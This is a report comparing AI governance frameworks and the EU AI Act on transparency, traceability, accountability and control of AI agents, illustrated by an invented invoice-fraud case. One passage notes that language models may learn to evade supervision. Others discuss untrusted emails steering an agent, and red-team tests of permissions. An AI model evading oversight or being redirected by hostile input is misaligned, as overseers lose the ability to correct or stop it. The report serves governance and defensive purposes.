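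In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The original version put traceability under "robustness, security and safety". The 2024 revision moved it to accountability, which the OECD called "the most appropriate principle". The revision also added a clause under robustness on being able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

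In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on AI ethics that mentions traceability under both accountability and transparency. More surprisingly, its principle on human oversight includes the duty to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible. Its principle on transparency includes the chance to ask a designated member of staff to review and correct a decision, even though this offers a simple kind of forum and some power to reverse what the AI did.

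The US defence department adopted five principles in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *A Closer Look*, from the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), gives their wording. "Traceable" means that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and its operation, including through transparent and auditable methods and documentation. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, this principle concerns what people understand. It does not explicitly require a record linking an action to whoever authorised it. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. "Responsible" keeps personnel responsible for AI but does not specify to whom they answer.

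A presidential order from the same year, on AI elsewhere in the federal government, grouped the words differently again. NIST's draft taxonomy of AI risk (2021) listed "responsible and traceable", "transparent" and "accountable" as separate items.

NIST then made "accountable and transparent" a single characteristic in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, this characteristic covers who made deployment decisions and when, which is part of traceability. The ability to shut a system down comes under "safe". NIST's older catalogue of security controls paired accountability with traceability, so NIST's own groupings have varied. The AI framework is now under revision.

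| Framework | Transparency | Traceability | Accountability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Its own heading | Under transparency | Its own heading | Mainly "human agency and oversight" |
| OECD, 2019 | With explainability | Under robustness, security and safety | Its own heading | "Capacity for human determination", under human-centred values |
| OECD, 2024 | With explainability | Under accountability | Its own heading | Oversight under human rights, override under robustness |
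| UNESCO, 2021 | With explainability | Under both accountability and transparency | With responsibility | Mainly "human oversight and determination" |
| US defence department, 2020 | Part of "traceable" | Its own heading, but mostly about staff understanding | No heading; closest to "responsible" | "Governable" |
| NIST, 2023 | Joined with accountability | No heading; partly under "accountable and transparent" | Joined with transparency | Mainly under "safe" |

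### What the grouping changes

If the retailer's staff think of traceability as part of transparency, they might try to show that the invoice agent is traceable by publishing only a description of the model, the data and the tests. They still couldn't trace the wrong payment if nobody had linked it to the sub-agent's reply.

If the staff think of traceability as part of accountability, they are more likely to ask whether an investigator could use the records. An auditor could test this by picking 20 past payments and trying to find the message that prompted each one, the agent's configuration at the time and the person who set the approval limit. If the auditor succeeded for only 14, the retailer would need to improve its records, and publishing a better description of the agent would not raise the number.

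Treating traceability as a safety matter brings a different risk. Engineers might keep logs mainly to find bugs and delete them after a month, before the supplier has complained.

The choice of heading has only a limited effect, though. The OECD's 2019 clause already called for records that would support "responses to inquiry", and moving it in 2024 hardly changed its wording. The EU guidelines recognise that traceability helps auditors. Anyone who reads either text in full will learn that documents alone are not enough. The headings probably matter most when a company turns them into a checklist or divides them among departments, for example by assigning transparency to the people who write manuals and accountability to internal audit.

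NIST puts accountability and transparency under one heading on the grounds that "accountability presupposes transparency". It defines transparency as the extent to which information is available to people who interact with the system. The claim is too strong under that definition, because a company can give its account in confidence, without informing those people. NIST's more cautious statement that transparency is often necessary for redress is easier to defend.

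The joint heading also makes it easy to substitute one property for the other. Most of the text under it is about information, and none of it specifies a forum or consequences. A provider could respond with a long system card and still leave customers with no way to demand an answer. Setting up accountability structures is part of the framework's "govern" function, but a company that worked only from the list of characteristics would miss this.

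Dividing control between headings, as the OECD does, can also cause trouble. One team at the retailer might write a policy allowing finance staff to stop any payment, while another builds a stop function that only engineers can use, and each could report that it had followed its principle. The OECD still has a good reason for the division, because whether people should be able to intervene is a different question from whether the mechanism works.

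Small differences in wording also affect when control applies. The US defence principle covers deactivating "systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The invoice agent arguably showed no such behavior, because its designers intended it to accept the checking service's reply and pay. The OECD's clause also covers systems that risk causing undue harm, so it fits the case better.

### Principles that change status

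Principles can also lose influence without anyone repealing them. The Department of Defense's 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a historical collection on the department's website, with a warning that some information there may be outdated. In January 2026, the department, now calling itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that orders officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with it. The strategy neither names nor repeals the five principles.

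It does set different priorities. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles are policy, so the board might be able to waive requirements that rest only on them. It is unclear how far the "traceable" and "governable" principles will still be applied in practice.

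The strategy also shows that accountability depends on what the account covers. Each of its seven leading projects, two of which are mainly about AI agents, must have a "single accountable leader" and demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, so each has an account-giver and a forum. However, the Department of War wants the monthly reports to focus on how fast the projects deploy AI. A leader could do well by that measure while running an agent that nobody can trace or stop.

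### Standards that someone can test

Technical standards can make such words more precise by specifying what assessors should look for. IEEE 7001, the engineering association IEEE's standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels for users are roughly as follows. The examples are invented.

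| Level | What the user receives | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The employee sees only completed payments |
| 1 | A manual explaining how the system behaves | A guide describes how the agent checks bank details |
| 2 | Interactive training | The employee practises on simulated invoices |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | The employee asks why it changed the account number |
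| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | The employee asks what it would do with new details sent by email |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user | The agent explains each step as it works, in more detail for unusual payments |

To test level 3, an assessor could have the agent process a batch of invoices, stop it after various actions, and ask each time why it took the last one. The answer should be immediate, short, and specific to that action. "I changed the account number because the checking service confirmed it" would pass. A link to the manual would fail, and so would an answer from the system provider's support team the next morning.

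Level 4 would have been more useful to the retailer. If an employee had asked the agent what it would do when the checking service confirmed an account number received by email, the answer might have revealed the weakness before the fraud. But an agent built on a language model may mispredict its own behaviour, just as it may give unfaithful reasons for its past behaviour. An assessor should therefore also run the scenario and compare the agent's behaviour with its prediction.

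IEEE 7001 weakens the objection to treating traceability as part of transparency. Investigators are one of its audiences, and its transparency levels for them concern what the system records and how well they can use the recording, so a published manual would not be enough. Grouping the two seems to do little harm when the standard specifies the audience and what that audience must be able to do.

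The standard leaves it to the buyer or regulator to choose the level a system must reach. They should look at each audience's result separately, because an average can be wrong for every audience. For example, an agent might reach level 4 for finance staff and level 0 for the supplier, which would average to 2.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, makes part of accountability testable by setting requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Senior managers must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and make sure people know about them. The standard's list of controls covers dividing responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers, and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

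An assessor visiting the retailer could ask who is responsible for the invoice agent, then ask that person whether they know they are responsible and whether they can suspend the agent. If the chart names a clerk who has never heard of the agent, the retailer has a problem that the assessor would have missed by reading only a policy document.

A certificate under this standard covers the organisation's management system and does not assess individual agents. The retailer could have a good process for assigning roles and still set a poor payment threshold. The assigned roles can help a court or customer find the right person to question but, like a RACI chart, they do not give outsiders a right to an answer.

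### Schemes written for agents

Most of these texts cover AI in general. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a model for agents with three pillars: transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. The transparency pillar follows an agent from start to finish. A person sets the agent's goals and limits at the beginning, which the paper calls "a point of human control". A journal records the agent's activity, and people or authorised software can abort the task.

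This puts monitoring an agent and stopping it in the same pillar. The retailer might have a record of every payment and reasonably think it had covered most of transparency, even if nobody could abort a transfer. A later version, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), separates the two more clearly by placing mainly monitoring and records under transparency, and approval thresholds and intervention under trustworthiness.

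The accountability pillar is still mostly about traceability. Cheng and colleagues describe a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy, leading to a medical emergency. The customer may have been unclear, a restaurant worker may have failed to check, the agent may have passed on the wrong information, or the language model may have left the allergy out of its summary. A journal of each decision could show which of these happened. The pillar specifies little about who should judge the people and companies involved, or what consequences could follow.

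The example log in both papers, from an agent that writes group emails, shows how closely records and control can depend on each other. A language model read the progress records and concluded that it was time to ask for human approval. The system then sent the draft to the person who had started the task, who asked for a different event date. The log records these steps well, but the approval step depended on the model reading the records correctly. The approver had also requested the email, an arrangement that would be a poor safeguard for large payments.

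Cheng and colleagues present the model as a complement to frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, which do not prescribe how to govern an agent's growing autonomy while it runs. They describe their later example as an illustration, with no empirical evaluation, so it is too early to know whether the pillars help. The grouping may still spread because, they report, a consortium whose core members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and PayPal is writing industry guidelines based on it.

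NIST organises its work on agents by type of activity. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands, announced in February: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the aim is for agents to work securely and with one another, and the resulting guidelines will be voluntary. The identity research should help with traceability. None of the strands directly concerns accountability to outsiders, which is understandable because a protocol can carry an agent's identity from one company to another but can't determine whom the supplier may sue.

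National guidance in Asia groups the four in other ways, although the examples here were written for AI in general. China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a government expert committee, join controllability with trustworthiness, and state that people should be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or suspend it, at any time. Traceability comes under safety and transparency, and accountability has its own heading. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, issued by two ministries in 2024, put keeping logs under transparency but traceability under accountability. A Japanese retailer could therefore use the same log to satisfy both principles, though only accountability requires that the log make tracing possible.

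### One vocabulary or several

A shared vocabulary matters most when one organisation relies on another's claims. Suppose the system provider also sells to the US military and advertises its agent as "traceable" because its engineers understand the technology and have documented it well. The retailer might think "traceable" means that any payment can be reconstructed. The provider's claim would be true, but the retailer would discover the difference in meaning only after the fraud.

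The problem also seems to grow when nobody tackles it. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of the term and a sharp increase over time. Those articles are not about AI, and some of the conceptions may differ only slightly. Even so, researchers can hardly compare results when they use the term in so many ways.

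One argument for separate groupings is that settings differ. A military commander needs to know that staff understand a system and can switch it off, and the staff answer mainly up the chain of command. Someone who has lost a benefit payment needs the reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it, so UNESCO sensibly puts these side by side. An engineer can also reasonably classify logging under robustness, because logs help to find faults.

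Vague terms are also politically useful, because governments that would never agree on who should be able to punish a company can still agree that AI should be accountable. A single strict definition might have produced no agreement, or one that every country interpreted differently. It might also have imposed an early answer to a dispute that scholars such as Bovens and Koppell have not settled.

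These arguments are much stronger reasons for using different headings than for giving the terms different meanings. A defence department and a benefits office can organise their principles as they like and still mean the same thing by "traceable". NIST has published tables that match its characteristics to those of other frameworks, which helps companies that have to follow several. However, matching headings can hide differences in meaning. If a table links "accountable and transparent" to the OECD's accountability principle, a company might assume that its published documents also cover the OECD's traceability clause.

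Matching the tests would be safer. The retailer's contract could require the system provider to supply records for any payment from the past two years within two working days. These would be the agent's configuration, every tool call and reply, and the name of whoever approved the settings. The contract could leave out the word "traceable", and each company could classify the clause under whichever principle it preferred.

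## How the EU AI Act turns the four into duties

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns most of its duties to a specific party, usually the provider or the deployer of an AI system. A retailer can therefore look up what it and its system provider must each do, without first agreeing on what "traceable" means. But the most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the invoice agent is probably not one of them.

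### How the Act covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The invoice agent fits this definition because it works out from emails and invoices what to pay and then changes the retailer's records. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as the language model inside the agent can.

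One product therefore falls under two sets of rules. The model developer must document the model for companies that build on it, while the system provider is responsible for the finished agent, including its tools. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls into this category.

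A product may also contain more than one AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates work to three specialist sub-agents. Together they could count as one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are on the market independently. In the invoice case, the vendor sells its checking service separately, so the sub-agent is probably a second system with its own provider.

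The Act has no category for agents. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that the Commission considered adding agent-specific concepts when it proposed amendments to the Act, but decided against it. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the rules cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission describes its thinking on how to regulate agents as "only preliminary".

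### What makes an agent high-risk

An agent can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and judging whether individuals are creditworthy.

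The classification depends on an agent's purpose, not how it works. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while an identically built agent that summarises meetings normally is not. They list invoice processing as a typical task for finance agents, which become high-risk if they assess creditworthiness. The retailer's agent can send almost 10,000 euros to a stranger without approval, but the Act's high-risk category is mainly about threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' financial losses.

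Suppose the retailer also has the agent decide which individual customers may buy furniture on credit. The agent would then normally be high-risk. If the system provider had sold it only for paying invoices, the retailer would also become its provider under Article 25, because it had changed the agent's intended purpose. The retailer would take on duties it may be poorly equipped to meet, such as documenting how the agent was designed. The original provider would normally have to help, but the law firm Steptoe notes an exception if that provider had expressly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one.

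General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the provider may not know what its customers will use them for. Nannini and colleagues say the provider can either exclude high-risk uses through both its contracts and technical limits, or build the agent to meet the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. They warn that a general statement in the contract is not enough if the agent's tools make a high-risk use easy.

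Technical limits can be hard to design, though. A provider can refuse to connect its agent to recruitment software, but an agent that can read and compare documents can still rank job applicants by their CVs. Blocking every such use might remove much of what customers pay for.

### Which duties serve which property

The table sorts the main articles by the property they chiefly serve. Apart from Articles 50 and 99, the duties concern high-risk systems.

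| Article | Main property | Who must do what | Also serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Transparency | The provider makes the system's output interpretable and gives deployers instructions for use | Control and traceability |
| 50 | Transparency | The provider ensures that people know they are dealing with AI and marks generated content; the deployer labels deepfakes and some published text | Accountability |
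| 86 | Transparency | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | Accountability |
| 11 | Traceability | The provider documents the system before selling it and keeps the documents up to date | Accountability |
| 12 | Traceability | The provider builds in automatic logging | Control |
| 19 | Traceability | The provider keeps the logs under its control | Accountability |
| 26(6) | Traceability | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Accountability |
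| 14 | Control | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Transparency |
| 26(2) | Control | The deployer gives oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Accountability |
| 17 | Accountability | The provider runs a quality management system that assigns responsibilities to its staff | Traceability |
| 25 | Accountability | Whoever changes a system in certain ways takes on the provider's duties, and suppliers agree in writing to help the provider | Transparency |
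| 73 | Accountability | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Transparency |
| 99 | Accountability | Member states set penalties, including fines | None directly |

The three transparency articles serve different audiences. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that cover the system's limitations, human oversight measures and how to collect and interpret logs. If such instructions had warned the retailer that its agent accepts any reply from the checking service, the retailer could have added its own check. Article 50 is mostly for people who interact with an AI system or see its output.

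Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. A customer whom the agent refused credit could ask the retailer to explain clearly the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is the first step towards accountability, but it does not entitle the customer to a different decision. The retailer may also find the decision hard to explain, because an agent's written reasoning can leave out what determined its choice.

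The Act comes closest to defining traceability in Article 12, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces. A system must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to helping the provider monitor it after sale, and to helping the deployer monitor it during use. None of these purposes explicitly includes linking an action to whoever authorised it. A log might therefore satisfy Article 12 without recording who at the retailer decided that small payments need no approval.

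Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. A customer may not discover until the following year that the agent refused them credit because of somebody else's debts. Other laws may require a company to keep its records for longer, and a careful retailer that expected disputes would do so anyway, as far as data protection law allowed.

Article 14 contains most of the Act's requirements on control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits and monitor it, to remain aware of automation bias, to interpret its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

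Some of these abilities, such as reversing the output, are easier to provide for a system that only recommends payments than for one that makes them. Stopping an agent may leave a task half finished, so the provider has to work out what a safe state would be. In the invoice case, a safe state would require restoring the supplier's old bank details.

The experiments with human reviewers suggest that being aware of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Article 26(2) helps by requiring the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary authority as well as training. An employee who notices a bad decision but has to wait for a manager to stop the agent would not meet that standard.

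The accountability articles create a forum with real power, because national authorities can investigate and fine companies. The maximum fine for breaching most duties, including those in Article 50, is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single payment of 9,400 euros to the wrong account would probably not have to be reported.

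These articles do less for people harmed by an AI system. They can complain to an authority under Article 85, but any fine that results does not compensate them. The Act leaves compensation to contract law, national negligence rules and, for some kinds of harm, the Product Liability Directive. The Act therefore makes companies accountable mainly to regulators.

### What agents must tell people

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how this duty applies to agents that handle correspondence, make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things.

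An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot reliably tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it should design and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely, including contact with a person who represents a company.

If the invoice agent emails the supplier's bookkeeper, for example, it should say that it is an AI agent acting for the retailer. The provider of the retailer's system has this duty even if an employee can review the emails, unless the employee properly reviews and sends them.

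Article 50(1) does not cover calls between AI systems if their output is not intended to reach a person. It probably would not cover the invoice agent's exchange with the checking service, even though the false confirmation came from that exchange. The guidelines do say that an agent should identify itself to the people instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on another AI system's output. This might remind a finance employee that no person had checked the account, but it would not show how reliable the check was.

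Article 50(1) mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, so telling them whom an agent acts for goes beyond its wording. The Commission says this addition is needed for transparency about delegated authority and accountability for the consequences. Commenting on a draft, Conventus Law also called requiring disclosure where contact with a person is only plausible a "meaningful expansion".

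The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could contest these points. But it would gain little, since complying may take only one sentence in an email. The name of the company behind the agent is probably more useful to the supplier than the fact that the agent is software, because the supplier then knows whom to contact about a missing payment.

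A dishonest agent can give a false name, so disclosure works best with a way to verify it, such as the signed tokens and IDs that would support traceability.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did so because, according to the regulation's introduction, delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

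| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 in general |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the high-risk duties were delayed by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. The Commission had proposed starting the countdown to these duties once standards or other compliance tools were available. Nannini and colleagues note that Parliament and the member states' governments both preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. But the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again.

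Transparency is therefore the only one of the four properties that the Act now makes a general duty for agent providers. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants must already make sure the agent tells them it is AI, but has until December 2027 to meet the Act's logging and human oversight requirements. Data protection and employment law apply in the meantime.

### How the standard-writers drew the lines

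Technical standards are meant to specify how providers can meet the high-risk requirements. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then demonstrate compliance directly.

The standard-writers initially put logging, transparency and human oversight into one document, Part 1 of the draft European standard EN 18229, according to the entry from Serbia's standards body (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*). The three subjects follow the order of Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act.

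By May 2026 the European standards bodies had separated logging from transparency and human oversight. The version of Part 1 that they sent to their members for comment and voting, described in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. A new Part 3 was to cover transparency and human oversight, according to the March entry in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). But the German standards body's entry for Part 3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), describes an August draft that covers only human oversight. The abstract does not mention transparency.

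Separating logging from oversight makes sense, because a provider can be good at one and bad at the other. An assessor could test whether the log shows why the agent refused a customer credit, and separately whether an employee can suspend the agent before the next refusal. The risk is that each document is written as if the other covers the connection between logging and oversight, such as how quickly information from the log reaches the overseer.

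The logging part is closely related to ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), it defines common logging capabilities and requirements, along with an information model, a shared way of structuring the entries. Nannini and colleagues explain that it supplies the detail for putting EN 18229-1's logging requirements into practice. It could also make the retailer's log easier to compare with the vendor's.

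None of the three documents was final when last reported on. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. Part 3 of EN 18229 was still a draft in August.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues explain that the standard covers risks to the organisation itself, while the quality management required by Article 17 concerns risks to people outside it. For example, the retailer might treat a wrongly refused customer as a small loss of sales, although the refusal could leave the customer without a bed. A separate draft European standard, EN 18286, is meant to cover Article 17.

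### Overseeing agents that change

Nannini and colleagues argue that two parts of the Act are especially hard to apply to agents. The first is human oversight. A language model learns from text that includes many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and later training may accidentally reward it for doing the same. An agent's provider therefore cannot establish effective oversight just by instructing the agent to accept it.

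They conclude that the limits have to work outside the model. The Act supports this reading. One of its recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. A spending limit in the payment software meets that description. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly want oversight to shift towards the software layer that coordinates agents, because interactions between agents create new risks.

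The Act does not require a person to approve every action, which would create a bottleneck. Nannini and colleagues suggest that when an action needs approval, the software should pause only the steps that depend on that action. While an employee considers one credit application, for example, the agent could continue with the others. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone.

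The other difficulty concerns conformity assessment, in which the provider, or sometimes an outside body, checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

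Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Planned adaptation:** The agent chooses among documented tools or looks up new information. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning:** The model's weights change as it learns from use. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
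- **Unplanned drift:** The agent gradually behaves differently, for example because its memory fills up or it finds new ways to combine its tools. Nobody may notice when it leaves the limits of what the provider assessed.

The rules fit unplanned drift worst, because they were designed for separate events such as a software update. Suppose the credit agent referred 5% of applications to an employee when the provider assessed it. In the next 1,000 applications, chance alone would usually produce between 36 and 64 referrals. If there were only 20, the provider should investigate.

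But the count would not show whether the agent had become overconfident or the applicants had become easier to judge. It would also miss any change nobody was measuring, such as a new tendency for the agent to trust emailed payslips.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and setting thresholds that trigger a new assessment. This would make drift easier to trace, but they acknowledge that no one has yet published the methods needed to evaluate drift in systems of several agents.

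They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements, and present this as current law. That was premature, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply in April 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. Their argument is better read as a warning about December 2027. It also covers only drift that a provider cannot trace, so an agent that starts each task with an empty memory and a fixed set of tools may be much less affected.

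### Whether the existing text is enough

There is a fairly strong case for leaving the Act's text unchanged. Its definition of an AI system already includes autonomy and adaptation after release. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy, and Article 12 requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications. Nannini and colleagues themselves accept that the framework addresses the risks of agents in principle.

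A legal definition of "agent" could also become outdated quickly because, as the Commission notes, the boundary between agents and other AI is still moving. It would not help a provider measure drift either. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) adds that greater autonomy may change which safeguards are reasonable, but does not transfer responsibility from the company to the agent.

Critics can object that general duties are of limited use if nobody knows how to meet them. Nannini and colleagues find that the draft standards do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, accumulate memory across sessions, or connect to new tools during a task. A provider could follow every standard and still have to work out for itself how to handle these capabilities. This gap is mostly a reason for better standards and guidance, which the Commission can pursue without amending the Act.

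The more serious weakness is the Act's scope. Nannini and colleagues find no EU rule that requires providers of agents that are not high-risk to ensure in advance that normal operation does not harm people. The Cyber Resilience Act covers many software products, but it deals with security rather than safety in general. Even if there were a better standard for logging or oversight, nobody would have to apply it to an agent that only pays invoices.

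Data protection law covers part of this gap. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents that includes a test, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. An agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. The invoice agent read emails from strangers, had access to suppliers' bank details and could send money without approval, so it would fail this test if any of those suppliers were self-employed.

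## What each requires at each stage and of each party

EU law places few AI-specific duties on the companies behind an agent that only pays invoices. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* does cover such an agent, but it is voluntary. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5, dated May 2026 and updated in June, reflects feedback from more than 60 companies.

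| Part of the framework | What the deployer should do | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's tools and autonomy, and give it its own identity | Control and traceability |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Divide responsibilities, require approval at important points, and check that reviewers stay effective | Accountability and control |
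| Implement technical controls and processes | Build in limits, test, release gradually, keep logs, and review changes | Control and traceability |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact, and train those who oversee it | Transparency and control |

Much of the part on accountability is about control. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, sums that part up as defining the checkpoints that need human approval. An approver can stop a payment, but that doesn't entitle the supplier to an explanation. In the framework itself, IMDA goes further and tells deployers to give users a human contact if they are unhappy with a decision, and enough information to hold the organisation accountable. But this advice is about users, and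 the supplier in the invoice case never used the agent.

### From first choice to retirement

The table names the party best placed to provide each property at each stage. It combines IMDA's advice with steps that follow from the definitions of the four terms, especially for retirement, which IMDA barely covers.

| Stage | Transparency | Traceability | Accountability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
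| Choosing the use | System provider discloses what the agent can do and how it handles data | Deployer records who approved the use and why | Deployer's managers name an owner | Deployer decides what the agent may never do |
| Design | System provider documents tools and limits | System provider builds in identities and log fields | Deployer and suppliers agree who answers for what | System provider builds limits and a stop function outside the model |
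| Testing | Testers report failures as well as successes | Testers record the exact version they tested | Owner decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Testers attempt forbidden actions and try the stop function |
| Gradual release | Deployer tells the first users what to expect | Deployer records who used which version | Owner approves each expansion | Deployer restricts users, tools and systems |
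| Operation | Deployer tells people that they are dealing with an agent | Deployer and vendors keep logs that link up | Owner answers for results and for the quality of reviews | Reviewers approve, interrupt or stop |
| Change of model or tool | Supplier gives notice in advance | Deployer records the old and new versions | A named person approves the change | Deployer can delay the change or go back |
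| Incident | Deployer tells the people affected | Every party preserves its records | Deployer answers to those harmed, and suppliers answer to the deployer | Deployer stops the agent and reverses what it can |
| Retirement | Deployer tells users where to turn instead | Deployer keeps the logs and a way to read them | Someone still answers for past actions | Deployer cancels permissions and scheduled tasks |

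A companion report in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also sorts principles for agents by stage. It places traceable identity and auditability under design, and interruptibility and human oversight under operation. A stop function is most useful during operation, but someone must build it well before then.

### Choosing and designing

IMDA advises deployers to estimate how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The harm depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and exposure to outside systems. The invoice agent is risky on nearly all of these factors. IMDA also notes that some tasks suit ordinary rule-based software better. The retailer could let such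 software pay every invoice that exactly matches an order and an established bank account, and use an agent only to investigate the rest.

For the design stage, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted information can move through a system. At the retailer, the map would show a line from an outsider's email to the supplier's bank details and then to a payment. Anyone looking at it would probably ask what happens if the email is false. A list of the agent's permissions would be much less revealing, because each step looks acceptable by itself.

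One of the framework's case studies describes a more laborious way to break such a line. Stability Solutions, a company that builds record-keeping systems, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The retailer could do the same for messages about bank details, since such messages are presumably rare enough for a person to read.

### Testing and gradual release

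IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including which tools it calls and in what order, because an agent can take a dangerous step and still give a correct final answer. Testers should also repeat each test. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for this kind of testing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

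Some tests check permissions. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited with seven user accounts and four areas of business data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden areas, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Similarly, a tester at the retailer could pose as a fraudster and send the agent 50 fake requests to change bank details.

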